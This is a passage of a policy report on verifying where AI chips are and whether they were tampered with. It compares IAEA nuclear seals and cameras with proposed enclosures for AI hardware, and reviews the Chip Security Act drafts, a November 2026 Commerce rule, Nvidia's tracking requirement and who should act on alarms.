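SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports, from research published in July 2026, that a user could check a legitimate server and still send data to a compromised one. The remote attestation protocol establishes that the software is intact, but not which server the user has reached or where it is. An internet standards group working on the problem is adding formal verification, which checks a protocol's design mathematically. Until that work produces a remedy, a verifier has to be careful about treating a valid report as proof that every message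 in the same session came from the attested machine.

Some other chips are available with stronger physical protection. On 12 November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal devices for security-critical systems, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. The announcement suggests that chip makers treat protection from sophisticated physical attacks as a separate feature that some customers will pay for, although Versal devices are not data-centre GPUs. AI servers might get comparable protection from an enclosure around the hardware.

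The keys also need protection after a chip leaves service. Maarten Bron of Keysight, which makes electronic test equipment, told Semiconductor Engineering that if someone extracted a chip's identifying secrets, another processor could in theory impersonate it. A data centre may scrap thousands of GPUs when it upgrades, and each still contains a private key with a certificate. Revoking the certificates would make later reports signed with those keys fail verification, but Nvidia would first have to learn which chips the owner had scrapped.

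## Seals on installed hardware: nuclear safeguards and AI servers

Attestation doesn't show whether someone has opened a server's case or moved a GPU to another rack. A seal might show this, but the data-centre company would have the sealed hardware to itself for years and would sometimes have a good reason to open it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked under similar conditions since the 1960s. It seals nuclear material and equipment at sites controlled by the states it is checking, and its inspectors may not return for months or years.

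### What an IAEA seal is for

According to *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), the IAEA may apply seals and install its own cameras only if the state has agreed and the detailed arrangements between them specify it. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025.

Seals support material accounting, in which inspectors measure the nuclear material themselves and check the state's records. Nuclear Engineering International describes accounting as the basic measure. According to *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, accounting shows that the material is present at an inspection, while seals and cameras show that nothing changed before the next one. This "continuity of knowledge", as inspectors call it,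 lets them concentrate their measurements on a few key points instead of measuring everything again at each visit.

A sealing system consists of the container, the wire or cable that holds it shut, and the seal. The IAEA's 2011 handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* says inspectors must examine all three. As with a freight container, an intact seal doesn't prove that nobody got in, because they could have gone through a wall.

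The seals don't provide any physical protection, and the IAEA never meant them to. As Hymel (2014) writes in *Material Sealing and Monitoring*, "Seals are not locks!" The strength tests in ISO 17712 would therefore reveal very little about IAEA seals.

### Metal, fibre-optic and electronic seals

The best-known IAEA seal is a copper and brass cap no larger than a coin. The agency adopted it in 1966, adapting a seal that the US Internal Revenue Service used. Before a seal is used, staff mark the inside of the cap with random scratches and solder smears and photograph the marks. The inspector loops a wire around the item, threads the ends into the base of the seal and snaps the cap on. At a later visit, the inspector checks the wire and the container, then cuts the wire and takes the seal to IAEA headquarters in Vienna. Staff there compare the marks with the photographs.

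The seal also has a number, but it is identified by its scratches, because another cap stamped with the same number would have different scratches. By contrast, the consignee usually checks only the number of a bolt seal on a freight container.

Other seals let the inspector do the comparison on site. The Cobra seal uses a loop of many plastic optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of them at random, so light shone through the loop produces a pattern that differs between seals. For spent fuel under water, the IAEA uses bolts with metal discs scattered inside. An ultrasonic reader identifies each bolt by the arrangement of its discs, and a pin inside breaks if somebody tries to remove the bolt. The reader can still identify a broken bolt.

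The Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) monitors its fibre-optic loop by sending a pulse of light through it about eight times a second, and it records the date, time and duration of every opening. If somebody opens the housing, the seal erases the secret keys it uses to authenticate its messages, which makes it tamper-responsive. A backup battery that lasts about ten years reserves enough power for the erasure. EOSS also has the electronic authentication that the ISO standard for freight e-seals left out.

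| Seal | Identity | Sign of opening | Where staff check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Random scratches and solder marks | Damage to the wire or cap | Partly on site, then in Vienna |
| Field verifiable passive seal | Unique etched pattern | Differences from reference photographs | On site |
| Cobra | Random pattern of light through cut fibres | A changed pattern or damaged loop | On site |
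| Ultrasonic bolt | Random arrangement of metal discs | A broken pin | On site, often under water |
| EOSS | Secret keys | A log of openings, or erased keys | On site or remotely |

The field verifiable passive seal replaces the metal cap. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes it as an aluminium and polycarbonate device that needs no tools, battery or maintenance. The inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching the seal and, at the next visit, uses a special reader to compare new photographs with them. The IAEA is also replacing EOSS with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which it had installed at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025.

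### Cameras and accounts

An inspector who finds a broken seal knows that somebody opened the container but not what they did next, which cameras can help show. According to Sandia's slides, the time between pictures has to be shorter than the fastest possible removal of the material, and inspectors need two images to tell which way an item went. Opening an electronic seal can also trigger a camera.

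The holder might interfere with the cameras as well, so the IAEA puts them in tamper-indicating housings and protects their data with three layers of cryptography. In 2025 it was using deep learning to review the images at seven facilities in Canada, which saves inspectors a lot of time.

Cameras are most useful in storage areas, where little happens that could be mistaken for a removal. In a working data centre, technicians carry parts in and out all day. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that data centres typically already have round-the-clock cameras. These belong to the holder, so a verifier would need some independent reason to trust the footage.

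Inspectors use the accounts to detect what seals and cameras miss. At plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, the IAEA compares the state's declarations with its own measurements and analyses the differences statistically. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar comparison for data centres, in which inspectors would count the chips, check their identities, and compare the site's power use with what the declared chips should draw. Higher use than expected would suggest undeclared chips. Chips are easier to account for than nuclear powder or liquid because they come in whole units, each with its own identity.

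### How many seals, and what goes wrong

In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras. Its staff carried out 3,136 verifications, about one for every eight seals, and spent 14,302 days in the field. Most seals are simple and need no power. Around 2006 the agency used about 30,000 of these a year, compared with about 2,000 powered seals.

The IAEA's electronic seals, cameras and other monitoring systems are reliable. From July 2024 to June 2025, they were available more than 99.9% of the time, based on the number of failures per use. They also helped maintain continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where inspectors could not always reach the sites.

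The metal seal's main drawback is labour, because staff have to carry thousands of seals to Vienna and compare the scratches by eye. The result arrives after the inspector has left the site. The seal's age is also a problem, since White, Parada and colleagues (2024) warn in *Puck Passive Loop Seal* that the longer a design stays in use, the longer an adversary can exploit any weakness in it. An independent body assesses every sealing system for weaknesses before the IAEA authorises it. This is a sensible precaution, given that Johnston's teams also found ways past seals with a role in nuclear safeguards.

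Old seal designs are hard to replace. White and colleagues built a prototype seal at Sandia that turns black when air gets in. Of the 83 they assembled for testing, one changed colour without any tampering and four more did so when the researchers inserted the wire, a false-alarm rate of 6% before use. The working design also darkened with age, and after three or four months an inspector could have mistaken an untouched seal for an opened one.

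Containers get less attention than seals. Sandia's slides include the question "How do you verify a container you don't own?" Each facility chooses its own casks and storage vessels, so the IAEA needs different methods for different types. In Canada, the IAEA has used laser mapping to check casks of spent fuel. Data-centre companies also choose their own servers, and server cases vary in design and are built for technicians to open.

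A seal is of little use if inspectors can't reach it. In February 2026 the IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran because of the military conflict. The IAEA (2026) said in June that it had since carried out a routine inspection at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but had not inspected any other declared nuclear facility during the reporting period. It had gone nearly a year without access to verify Iran's declared enriched uranium. Iran had told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The seals in Iran may all be intact, but nobody outside the country can confirm it. An electronic seal that reports remotely would help only while it stayed connected.

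### Proposals for AI hardware

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes putting tamper-evident enclosures around the verifier's monitoring devices rather than the chips, much as the IAEA seals its own cameras. The devices might, for example, record a sample of the data passing between AI servers. Inspectors would routinely examine a random sample of the enclosures, and the inspected party's representatives would accompany them throughout, as in nuclear arms control. The inspected party could also limit what the devices send out. Sealing a monitoring device is easier than sealing a server, because the inspected party has no reason to open somebody else's device.

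*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design, called FlexHEG, that would enclose one or more AI chips with their memory and a "guarantee processor" that monitors what the chips do. The processor could sign a statement that a training run had stayed below an agreed amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. An attempted break-in would erase the signing keys and could disable the chips.

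Petrie and Aarne wrote the technical part of the proposal for ARIA, a British government research funder. They think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verifying past use, since it would stop anyone from tampering with a large number of devices undetected. A company that wants to make a binding promise about future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure. Otherwise the company could break the enclosure later, accept being found out, and keep using the chips.

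The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies more on people. It combines in-person inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and mechanisms on the chips, and cites the IAEA's seals and surveillance as a precedent. If the treaty's technical body decided that these measures could not give sufficient assurance about some hardware, the owner would have to switch it off, and inspectors or another approved mechanism would continually check that it stayed off.

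| Proposal | What it protects | What it would detect | Who would check | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Monitoring devices | Interference with the devices | Inspectors, by random sample | Paper |
| FlexHEG, tamper-evident | Chips and guarantee processor | Past attempts to get in | Inspectors | Paper |
| FlexHEG, tamper-responsive | Chips and guarantee processor | An attempt to get in, as it happens | Sensors in the enclosure | Paper; a related prototype measures chips' power use |
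| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | The chips | Missing, substituted or modified chips | Inspectors on site | Paper |
| Draft treaty | Declared AI hardware | Forbidden use, or use of hardware that should be off | Inspectors and cameras | Draft text |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says checking chips for tampering would be easy if they were tamper-evident to begin with. Somebody would first have to make and install such chips, which is a major requirement.

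Companies already sell tamper-responsive enclosures, but for machines much smaller than AI servers. Petrie and Aarne found four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic equipment. These devices protect processors that store and use secret keys. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, though someone did break an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably get past even the best enclosures available, but they can't say how much that would cost per device. The cost matters because an attack that costs $1 million per chip would be no use to a smuggler with 10,000 chips to unlock.

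They wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, but building it into the chips would take longer. They estimate one to four years to change the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones at the forefront of AI development, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in all. If manufacturers had started when the paper came out in April 2025, the transition would be complete between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Adding an enclosure to existing hardware would be quicker, but an attacker might find it easier to separate from the chip.

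### Cooling, cables and repairs

An AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and all of it has to leave the enclosure. A barrier between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. A larger enclosure could hold the cooling plate too, but then air or liquid would have to pass through its walls. Petrie and Aarne discuss ways to do this without leaving an opening that could be used for tampering. They present these only as options, and the products they cite have to handle far less heat.

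Cables create a similar problem, because the seal protects only what is inside. Data that crosses the boundary needs encryption to stop outsiders from reading or changing it, and AI chips exchange a lot of data. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting an H100's fast links to other chips would take computing capacity equal to about 3% of the chip's own, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11%. It therefore makes sense to enclose the memory with the chip. Dedicated encryption circuits might lower both figures.

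Repairs are the most serious difficulty. A sealed cask of spent fuel can stay shut for years, but data-centre hardware breaks down. If 5% of the chips in a 72,000-chip data centre failed each year, there would be 3,600 chip failures annually, or about ten a day. Fans, power supplies and cables would add more.

The IAEA already faces a milder version of this problem. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) discusses Sweden's planned underground store for spent fuel, where somebody will have to seal and unseal transport casks roughly every day for decades. Sending an IAEA inspector each time would be too burdensome, so the idea is to let the state's own operators do it. The IAEA already lets operators attach EOSS seals, provided an inspector verifies each one before it is removed.

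Data-centre technicians could presumably do the same. An electronic seal would record when they opened a server and for how long, so a verifier could compare its log with the repair records. But the seal wouldn't record what they did while the server was open. After each repair, the verifier would need new evidence, such as attestation reports, that the right chips were still inside, just as IAEA inspectors may have to measure material again after a seal fails.

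The alternative is never to open the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne prefer this for security and suggest including spare chips so that the system keeps working after a few failures. At a 5% annual failure rate, about 16 of the 72 chips in a rack would have failed after five years. How well spares work depends on how the chips are connected. In Nvidia's NVL72 racks, the chips connect through central switches, so the system can work around a failed chip fairly easily. Google's chips connect in a grid, where a single failure complicates the routes between the others.

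### Chip, server or rack

The choice of what to seal affects all of these problems at once. For the same data centre of 72,000 chips:

| | Chip | Server | Rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of seals | 72,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Heat from the chips inside each | 1.2 kW | 9.6 kW | 86 kW |
| Chip failures inside each per year | 0.05 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Chips exposed by one opening | 1 | 8 | 72 |
| What somebody could move with the seal intact | The chip | The server | The whole rack |

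A sealed chip is the easiest to maintain. When it fails, a technician replaces the whole sealed unit without opening it, although the verifier still has to record the new unit's identity. Tampering with the circuits on a chip also takes specialised equipment. But chip-level enclosures need the most help from the manufacturer and the most time to develop. They also don't show where a chip is, so a smuggler could ship a sealed chip to another country without touching the seal.

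Sealing racks requires the fewest seals and the least redesign, especially if the enclosure fits a standard rack. But someone would have to open each rack about every 100 days because of a failed chip, exposing the other 71 chips each time. Petrie and Aarne add that an attacker who got through one large enclosure would reach many chips, and that a larger surface has more room for flaws. Sealing servers falls in between. Each server would have to be opened for a failed chip about once every two and a half years, and more often for other parts.

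One data centre with a seal on every chip would have almost three times as many seals as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2023, but inspectors could check a random sample instead of all of them. If somebody had tampered with 1% of the 9,000 servers, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of the affected servers about 95% of the time. A sample of 300 would work about as well for 72,000 sealed chips, because the result depends mainly on the share tampered with. Sampling is much weaker against small-scale diversion. If only nine servers were affected, the sample would have about a 26% chance of including one, and those nine would hold chips worth over $2 million.

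False alarms would be expensive if the enclosure disabled its contents. If one in 1,000 enclosures had a false alarm each year, the data centre would lose about 72 chips annually, worth $2.2 million at $30,000 each, whether it sealed individual chips or whole racks. Sealing racks would make the losses come all at once instead of being scattered. With a tamper-evident seal, a false alarm would take up only an inspector's time.

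Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers might accept a cost increase of 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances ($2,400 to $4,800 on a $240,000 server), 5% to satisfy a regulation ($12,000), and 20% with strong political support ($48,000). A simple tamper-evident seal is therefore unlikely to be too expensive.

The IAEA's experience applies best to AI hardware that nobody is using, such as servers in a warehouse or chips that a treaty requires to stay off. Such hardware needs no cooling and few repairs, and cameras work well in a quiet storeroom. Seals would also cover hardware while it has no power, when timing checks and attestation don't work. However, an inspector would have to confirm that the servers were genuine before sealing them, because an intact seal does not rule out replicas.

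## Who runs the checks and who acts on an alarm

Somebody has to read and act on the results of seals, timing checks and attestation reports. Customs authorities and shippers settled long ago who does this for containers, but Congress and the US Commerce Department were still working it out for AI chips in early December 2026.

### Who answers for a container seal

The shipper records the seal number, and the shipping line sends it to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) before loading a container bound for the United States. After that, each party that takes over the container is supposed to check the seal. A company in CTPAT, the American customs security programme, must hold a container with a broken or mismatched seal, investigate, and notify CBP. The consignee usually has the strongest reason to report a problem, because it will have trouble claiming for missing goods if it signs for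 the container without noting the problem.

When a seal is bad, customs officers have a great advantage because the container is normally in front of them, at a port or border post. They can hold it while they check the papers, X-ray it or unpack it. They can seize any contraband they find, and if the goods match the declaration, the container can continue under a new seal. It is sensible that a bad seal leads to a closer look rather than straight to an accusation, because seals also break by accident.

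When customs authorities track containers on the road, someone else may respond first to an alarm, such as a response team in East Africa or the tracking operator in the Eurasian Economic Union.

Companies pay for most of the sealing and tracking. Shippers buy the bolt seals, Indian exporters buy their own electronic seals, and Eurasian carriers pay the tracking operators. When CBP selects a container for examination, the importer generally pays to have it moved and unpacked. Each day of delay costs the importer more, so the importer has good reason to answer CBP's questions quickly.

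### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main American proposal for chips is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. That August, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) reworked it as an addition to the annual defence bill. Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, left some questions open in this discussion draft.

The August draft covers chips and computers listed under a few US export control codes, chiefly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. It applies only to products marketed for AI data centres, so it excludes consumer graphics cards. It also exempts companies that manufacture chips designed by other firms.

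Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that permits location verification. The draft gives four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic certifications by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or by its subsidiary, that it can account for all the chips
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server
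- any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can verify location with "significant confidence"

An exporter might therefore comply without timing any replies. The certification option suits an American cloud company that runs its own data centre abroad, because the Secretary must first find that the company keeps continuous and secure control of the chips. A reseller would be unlikely to meet that condition. A tamper-evident seal on a server might count as a physical security mechanism, but it would not satisfy the requirement on its own, because it doesn't show where the server is.

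The requirement applies to a chip before its export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It would not cover chips already in foreign data centres until they were moved or sold. Chips can remain in service for five years or more, so the checks would take years to reach most of those abroad.

Anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export the chips would have to report promptly to the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on obtaining "credible information" of any of these:

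- The chip is somewhere other than the location in the licence application.
- Somebody has diverted it to a different user.
- Somebody has tampered with it or tried to, including by disabling or deceiving the security mechanism.

An exporter that never asks where its servers went may have no credible information to report under this duty. The container rules mostly avoid this weakness because a consignee sees a broken seal when the container arrives, whether it wants to or not. Exporters without a licence may have had no duty at all. In 2025, chips could go to Malaysia and Singapore without a licence, and both countries feature in the smuggling cases.

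The responsibilities compare as follows:

| | Container bound for the United States | AI chip under the August 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who records the item's identity | The shipper, with the seal number sent to CBP | The Commerce Department, if it chooses to |
| Who must report a problem | The CTPAT member that finds it | The licence holder, if it has credible information |
| Who responds | CBP, usually with the container in reach | BIS, usually with the chip abroad |
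| Who pays | Mostly shippers and importers | Left open |

The draft allows the Secretary to keep a record of every covered product, including its location and current user, and to demand the information needed to keep it. But the drafters had not decided what the record would contain, and left a note in the text asking, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" They also gave the Commerce Department two years to finish assessing better mechanisms, but only one year to report the results to Congress.

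### Kill switches

Supporters of the bill often say that it excludes kill switches. Under the last substantive clause of the August draft, nothing in the Act requires the Secretary to demand a mechanism that could undermine a chip's cybersecurity or hinder its capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Secretary would not have to require location hardware on the chip either.

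The clause removes an obligation but does not forbid the Secretary from requiring such mechanisms. The same draft orders an assessment of ways to prevent unauthorised use of chips and obliges the Secretary to require any enhancements the assessment identifies. A foreign buyer could reasonably want a firmer promise. However, the three mechanisms the draft names only detect diversion, and a Secretary who wanted a kill switch would have to justify its costs and the risk of new vulnerabilities.

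Without such a mechanism, BIS could not stop a diverted chip from working and would have to act against the exporter instead.

### What the House committee changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main passages and compares the deadlines with those of the May 2025 bill. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the quoted wording shows some important changes:

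| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring mechanisms | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Deadline for the reporting duty | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Deadline for assessing enhancements | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Are enhancements then compulsory? | Yes | Yes, within 2 years of the assessment | Only if the Secretary decides so |

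Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. If the committee's version became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms might not be required until December 2027, and enhanced ones not until December 2030. These are the latest dates, and the Commerce Department could move faster.

The committee also changed what a mechanism has to show. The August draft called for location verification, while the committee's version calls for reliable verification, as far as practicable, of whether somebody has illegally diverted the product to "destinations of concern". This is easier, because a landmark server in Singapore can show that a chip is not in mainland China without showing which Malaysian data centre it is in. But the narrower aim fits poorly with the newer licences for China, where the concern may be a transfer from one Chinese company to another. The August draft explicitly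 covers such transfers by requiring licence holders to report a change of user.

The reporting duty changed even more. Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would write a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* been diverted. A missing response would have to be reported, so there would no longer be an advantage in not checking. The rule would also produce many more reports. It would have to allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, much as the Eurasian rules treat a seal's silence as an incident only after two missed reports.

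The length of that allowance strongly affects how many cases BIS receives. Suppose that 100 chips out of 100,000 are silent on a given day, and that 90 of them respond again within a week. Immediate reporting would give BIS 100 cases, and reporting after a week would give it 10. Waiting would give a smuggler a week's start, but BIS has little chance of intercepting a server within days anyway, and a shorter list would let its investigators examine each case properly.

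Another version may delay the requirement itself. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed a chip security section for the 2026 defence bill that opens with an assessment of which mechanisms could reliably detect diversion. The assessment would begin on the day of enactment.

### The Act and the defence bill

As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Its supporters had attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

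In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the main package of amendments to the Senate's version would include it and two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. A letter published by the think tank American Compass asked negotiators to keep all three in the final bill, and noted that the AI Overwatch Act had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2.

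Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and that Scott's was the final approval needed. Negotiators were expected to release the text within days.

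Scott gave his approval shortly before a televised hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told Scott he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, but maintained that the company had complied with the rules. Public argument has largely moved from whether smuggling happens to who should detect it.

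The wording of the final bill matters as much as its passage, because the earlier versions differ on what a check must show and what triggers a report. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The committee's version would provide roughly that country-level check, though none of the four mechanisms is a tag. Late changes are also possible. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

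### The Commerce Department's November rule

BIS has meanwhile used its existing powers to issue an interim final rule, which a department can put into effect without first asking for public comment. BIS announced the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule deals mainly with Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres, which a location check can't detect.

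*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule that requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership from countries of concern. The rule also introduced a licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days to get the licences.

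According to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, an overseas data centre also needs a US licence to rent more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies based in China. Data centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. An H100 scores roughly 15,800 on the usual export-control measure, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers worth some $23 million.

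The rule puts the duty to investigate on companies that deal with the customer directly. This suits a case like Megaspeed's better than any seal or timing check, because the main doubt there was who ultimately owned the buyer. Its weakness is that the seller has to look for reasons to turn down a sale, though BIS can at least hold licensed exporters to account for what they missed. The licences for the five countries would also bring more exporters under a reporting duty like the one in the August draft.

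### Nvidia's own requirement

Non-US neoclouds will have to use Fleet Intelligence under a requirement that NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026. These customers would collect the evidence on NVIDIA's system, and BIS would examine it during its audits.

Voltgrid News pointed out that Nvidia gave no start date. The company also said it was considering outside candidates for the new post of chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board. It said it had a new vice president to lead a national security team. These posts matter because someone at Nvidia has to be able to stop a profitable sale.

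The requirement will affect companies in Southeast Asia most. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, gives the example of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm that set up its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia this year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

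Nvidia can enforce such conditions in ways that a government can't, because demand for its chips exceeds supply. A neocloud that loses its partner status may lose its place in the queue for chips. Faisal, citing a report in The Information, says Nvidia already asks neoclouds for customer lists before allocating chips, and can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule.

These threats are powerful against a company that wants to keep buying, but much less so against a shell company that plans to place one order and disappear. The requirement also does not cover buyers that are not cloud companies, such as the Chinese universities that C4ADS found buying restricted chips. A neocloud on Nvidia's "do not sell" list may still get chips from somebody else, as Megaspeed reportedly did.

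### The dispute over tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him that tracking was feasible. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

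A cosponsor's memory of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself, but two other developments make it hard to argue that a country-level check is infeasible. Grunewald's research had demonstrated timing on H100s, and less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia announced that its own location software would be compulsory for many customers. It is fairer to call the check untested, because nobody has publicly shown that the method works across a large fleet whose owners are trying to defeat it. The bill also allows audits, which need no new technology.

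Any function that communicates with the outside is something an attacker can try to exploit, and a flaw in a widely used chip could affect many data centres at once. Supporters answer that a timing check only requires the chip to return a signed reply and gives nobody control over it. Under the August draft, the Commerce Department would have to study whether enhanced mechanisms introduce vulnerabilities, estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale, and prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks. These safeguards apply only to the later enhancements. For the mechanisms due in the first year, the draft's only safeguard is a clause stating that nothing requires the Secretary to undermine cybersecurity.

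A central record of where every advanced AI chip is and who uses it creates a different risk. It would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services, so whoever kept it would have to protect it well.

**Privacy** depends heavily on the method. Pings alone are the least intrusive and least informative option, since a landmark server records only which chip replied and how long the reply took. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, such as each GPU's temperature and workload. The customer lists Nvidia reportedly demands are probably more sensitive to a cloud company than either. But a verifier that wants to know who is renting a chip will have to ask for some commercial information, because reply times and temperatures don't show it.

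In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, an opinion column on the conservative site Townhall, Tiahrt (2026) argues that the defence bill should leave out measures that would harm the AI chip industry. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China last quarter, according to Faisal, but the main threat to that business is the AI Overwatch Act. The Chip Security Act would reduce sales outside China if, for example, a buyer in Brazil preferred a foreign chip that did not report its location.

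To address this, the August draft would have the Secretary offer faster licensing for chips with better security and assess each year how foreign chips compete with American ones. The Secretary could waive the Act's requirements if foreign chips became plentiful enough to defeat its purpose and extending US controls to them did not solve the problem. The draft did not yet set a date for the first assessment.

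The number of sales the industry would lose is unknown, but some of the losses would be intended. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 466,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth about $14 billion, and an effective check would cost the industry part of that.

Rehman, one of the critics who think the bill is too weak, objects that it allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. A holder who knew the date could move incriminating equipment first. The Super Micro indictment describes a similar tactic, in which replicas were allegedly set out for an inspection.

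The Commerce Department could require surprise visits in its own rules, since "periodic" does not rule them out, but Rehman is right that nothing in the text makes it do so. Surprise inspections abroad also need the buyer's consent, and often the host government's. BIS could make the buyer's consent a condition of the licence, but it would have to negotiate with the host government for its consent.

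### One body for each chip

CTPAT relies on each firm in the chain to check the seal. That works tolerably well for a trip of a few weeks, but badly for a chip that may change hands several times over five years. Each firm may assume that another is keeping track, and a smuggler can succeed if even one firm fails to check.

CSET therefore recommends that a single entity know the intended location of a given chip, verify it, and report when the chip is somewhere else. The responsibility would stay with that entity however often the chip changed hands. CSET suggests three candidates, each with its own drawbacks:

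| Candidate | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Has the licences and the power to investigate | Needs chip identities and sales records from companies |
| The chip's designer | Issues the chip's keys and knows the first buyer | Earns money from the sales it would have to question |
| A trusted third party | Has no stake in the sale | Depends on others for data and for enforcement |

The advantages and difficulties in the table follow from each body's existing role. Even a designer acting in good faith has a conflict of interest. A manager who must decide whether 200 unresponsive chips justify accusing an important customer of smuggling will be tempted to wait another week.

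CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run both the landmark servers and the servers that receive the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia could still be responsible for the intended locations of its chips, but the third party would measure their actual locations. Currently, Nvidia both sells the chips and runs Fleet Intelligence, the service that estimates their location.

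Using an independent operator causes a problem of its own if the government can't access the data. Uganda's revenue authority had this problem when private firms ran its cargo tracking. BIS could certify only operators that give the government access to their data and keep it for a minimum period, as the Eurasian agreement requires of its operators.

CSET advises letting each responsible entity choose its own form of verification at first, which is in slight tension with central responsibility. After the testing period, BIS could require the method or methods it found most suitable, or keep the flexible approach. The trial would show which methods work before the government commits to any. But Indian Customs also let several vendors run their own systems, and its officers ended up with several applications and scanners. A common format for reports would avoid some of this duplication, even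 if the methods differed.

A central entity would also need a record of where each chip is supposed to be. The August draft allows the Commerce Department to keep one but doesn't require it, and Rehman says the committee's version also leaves it optional. Without a government record, that entity would have to work out the intended locations from the files of exporters, distributors and resellers, and some of those firms would have reason to keep their files incomplete.
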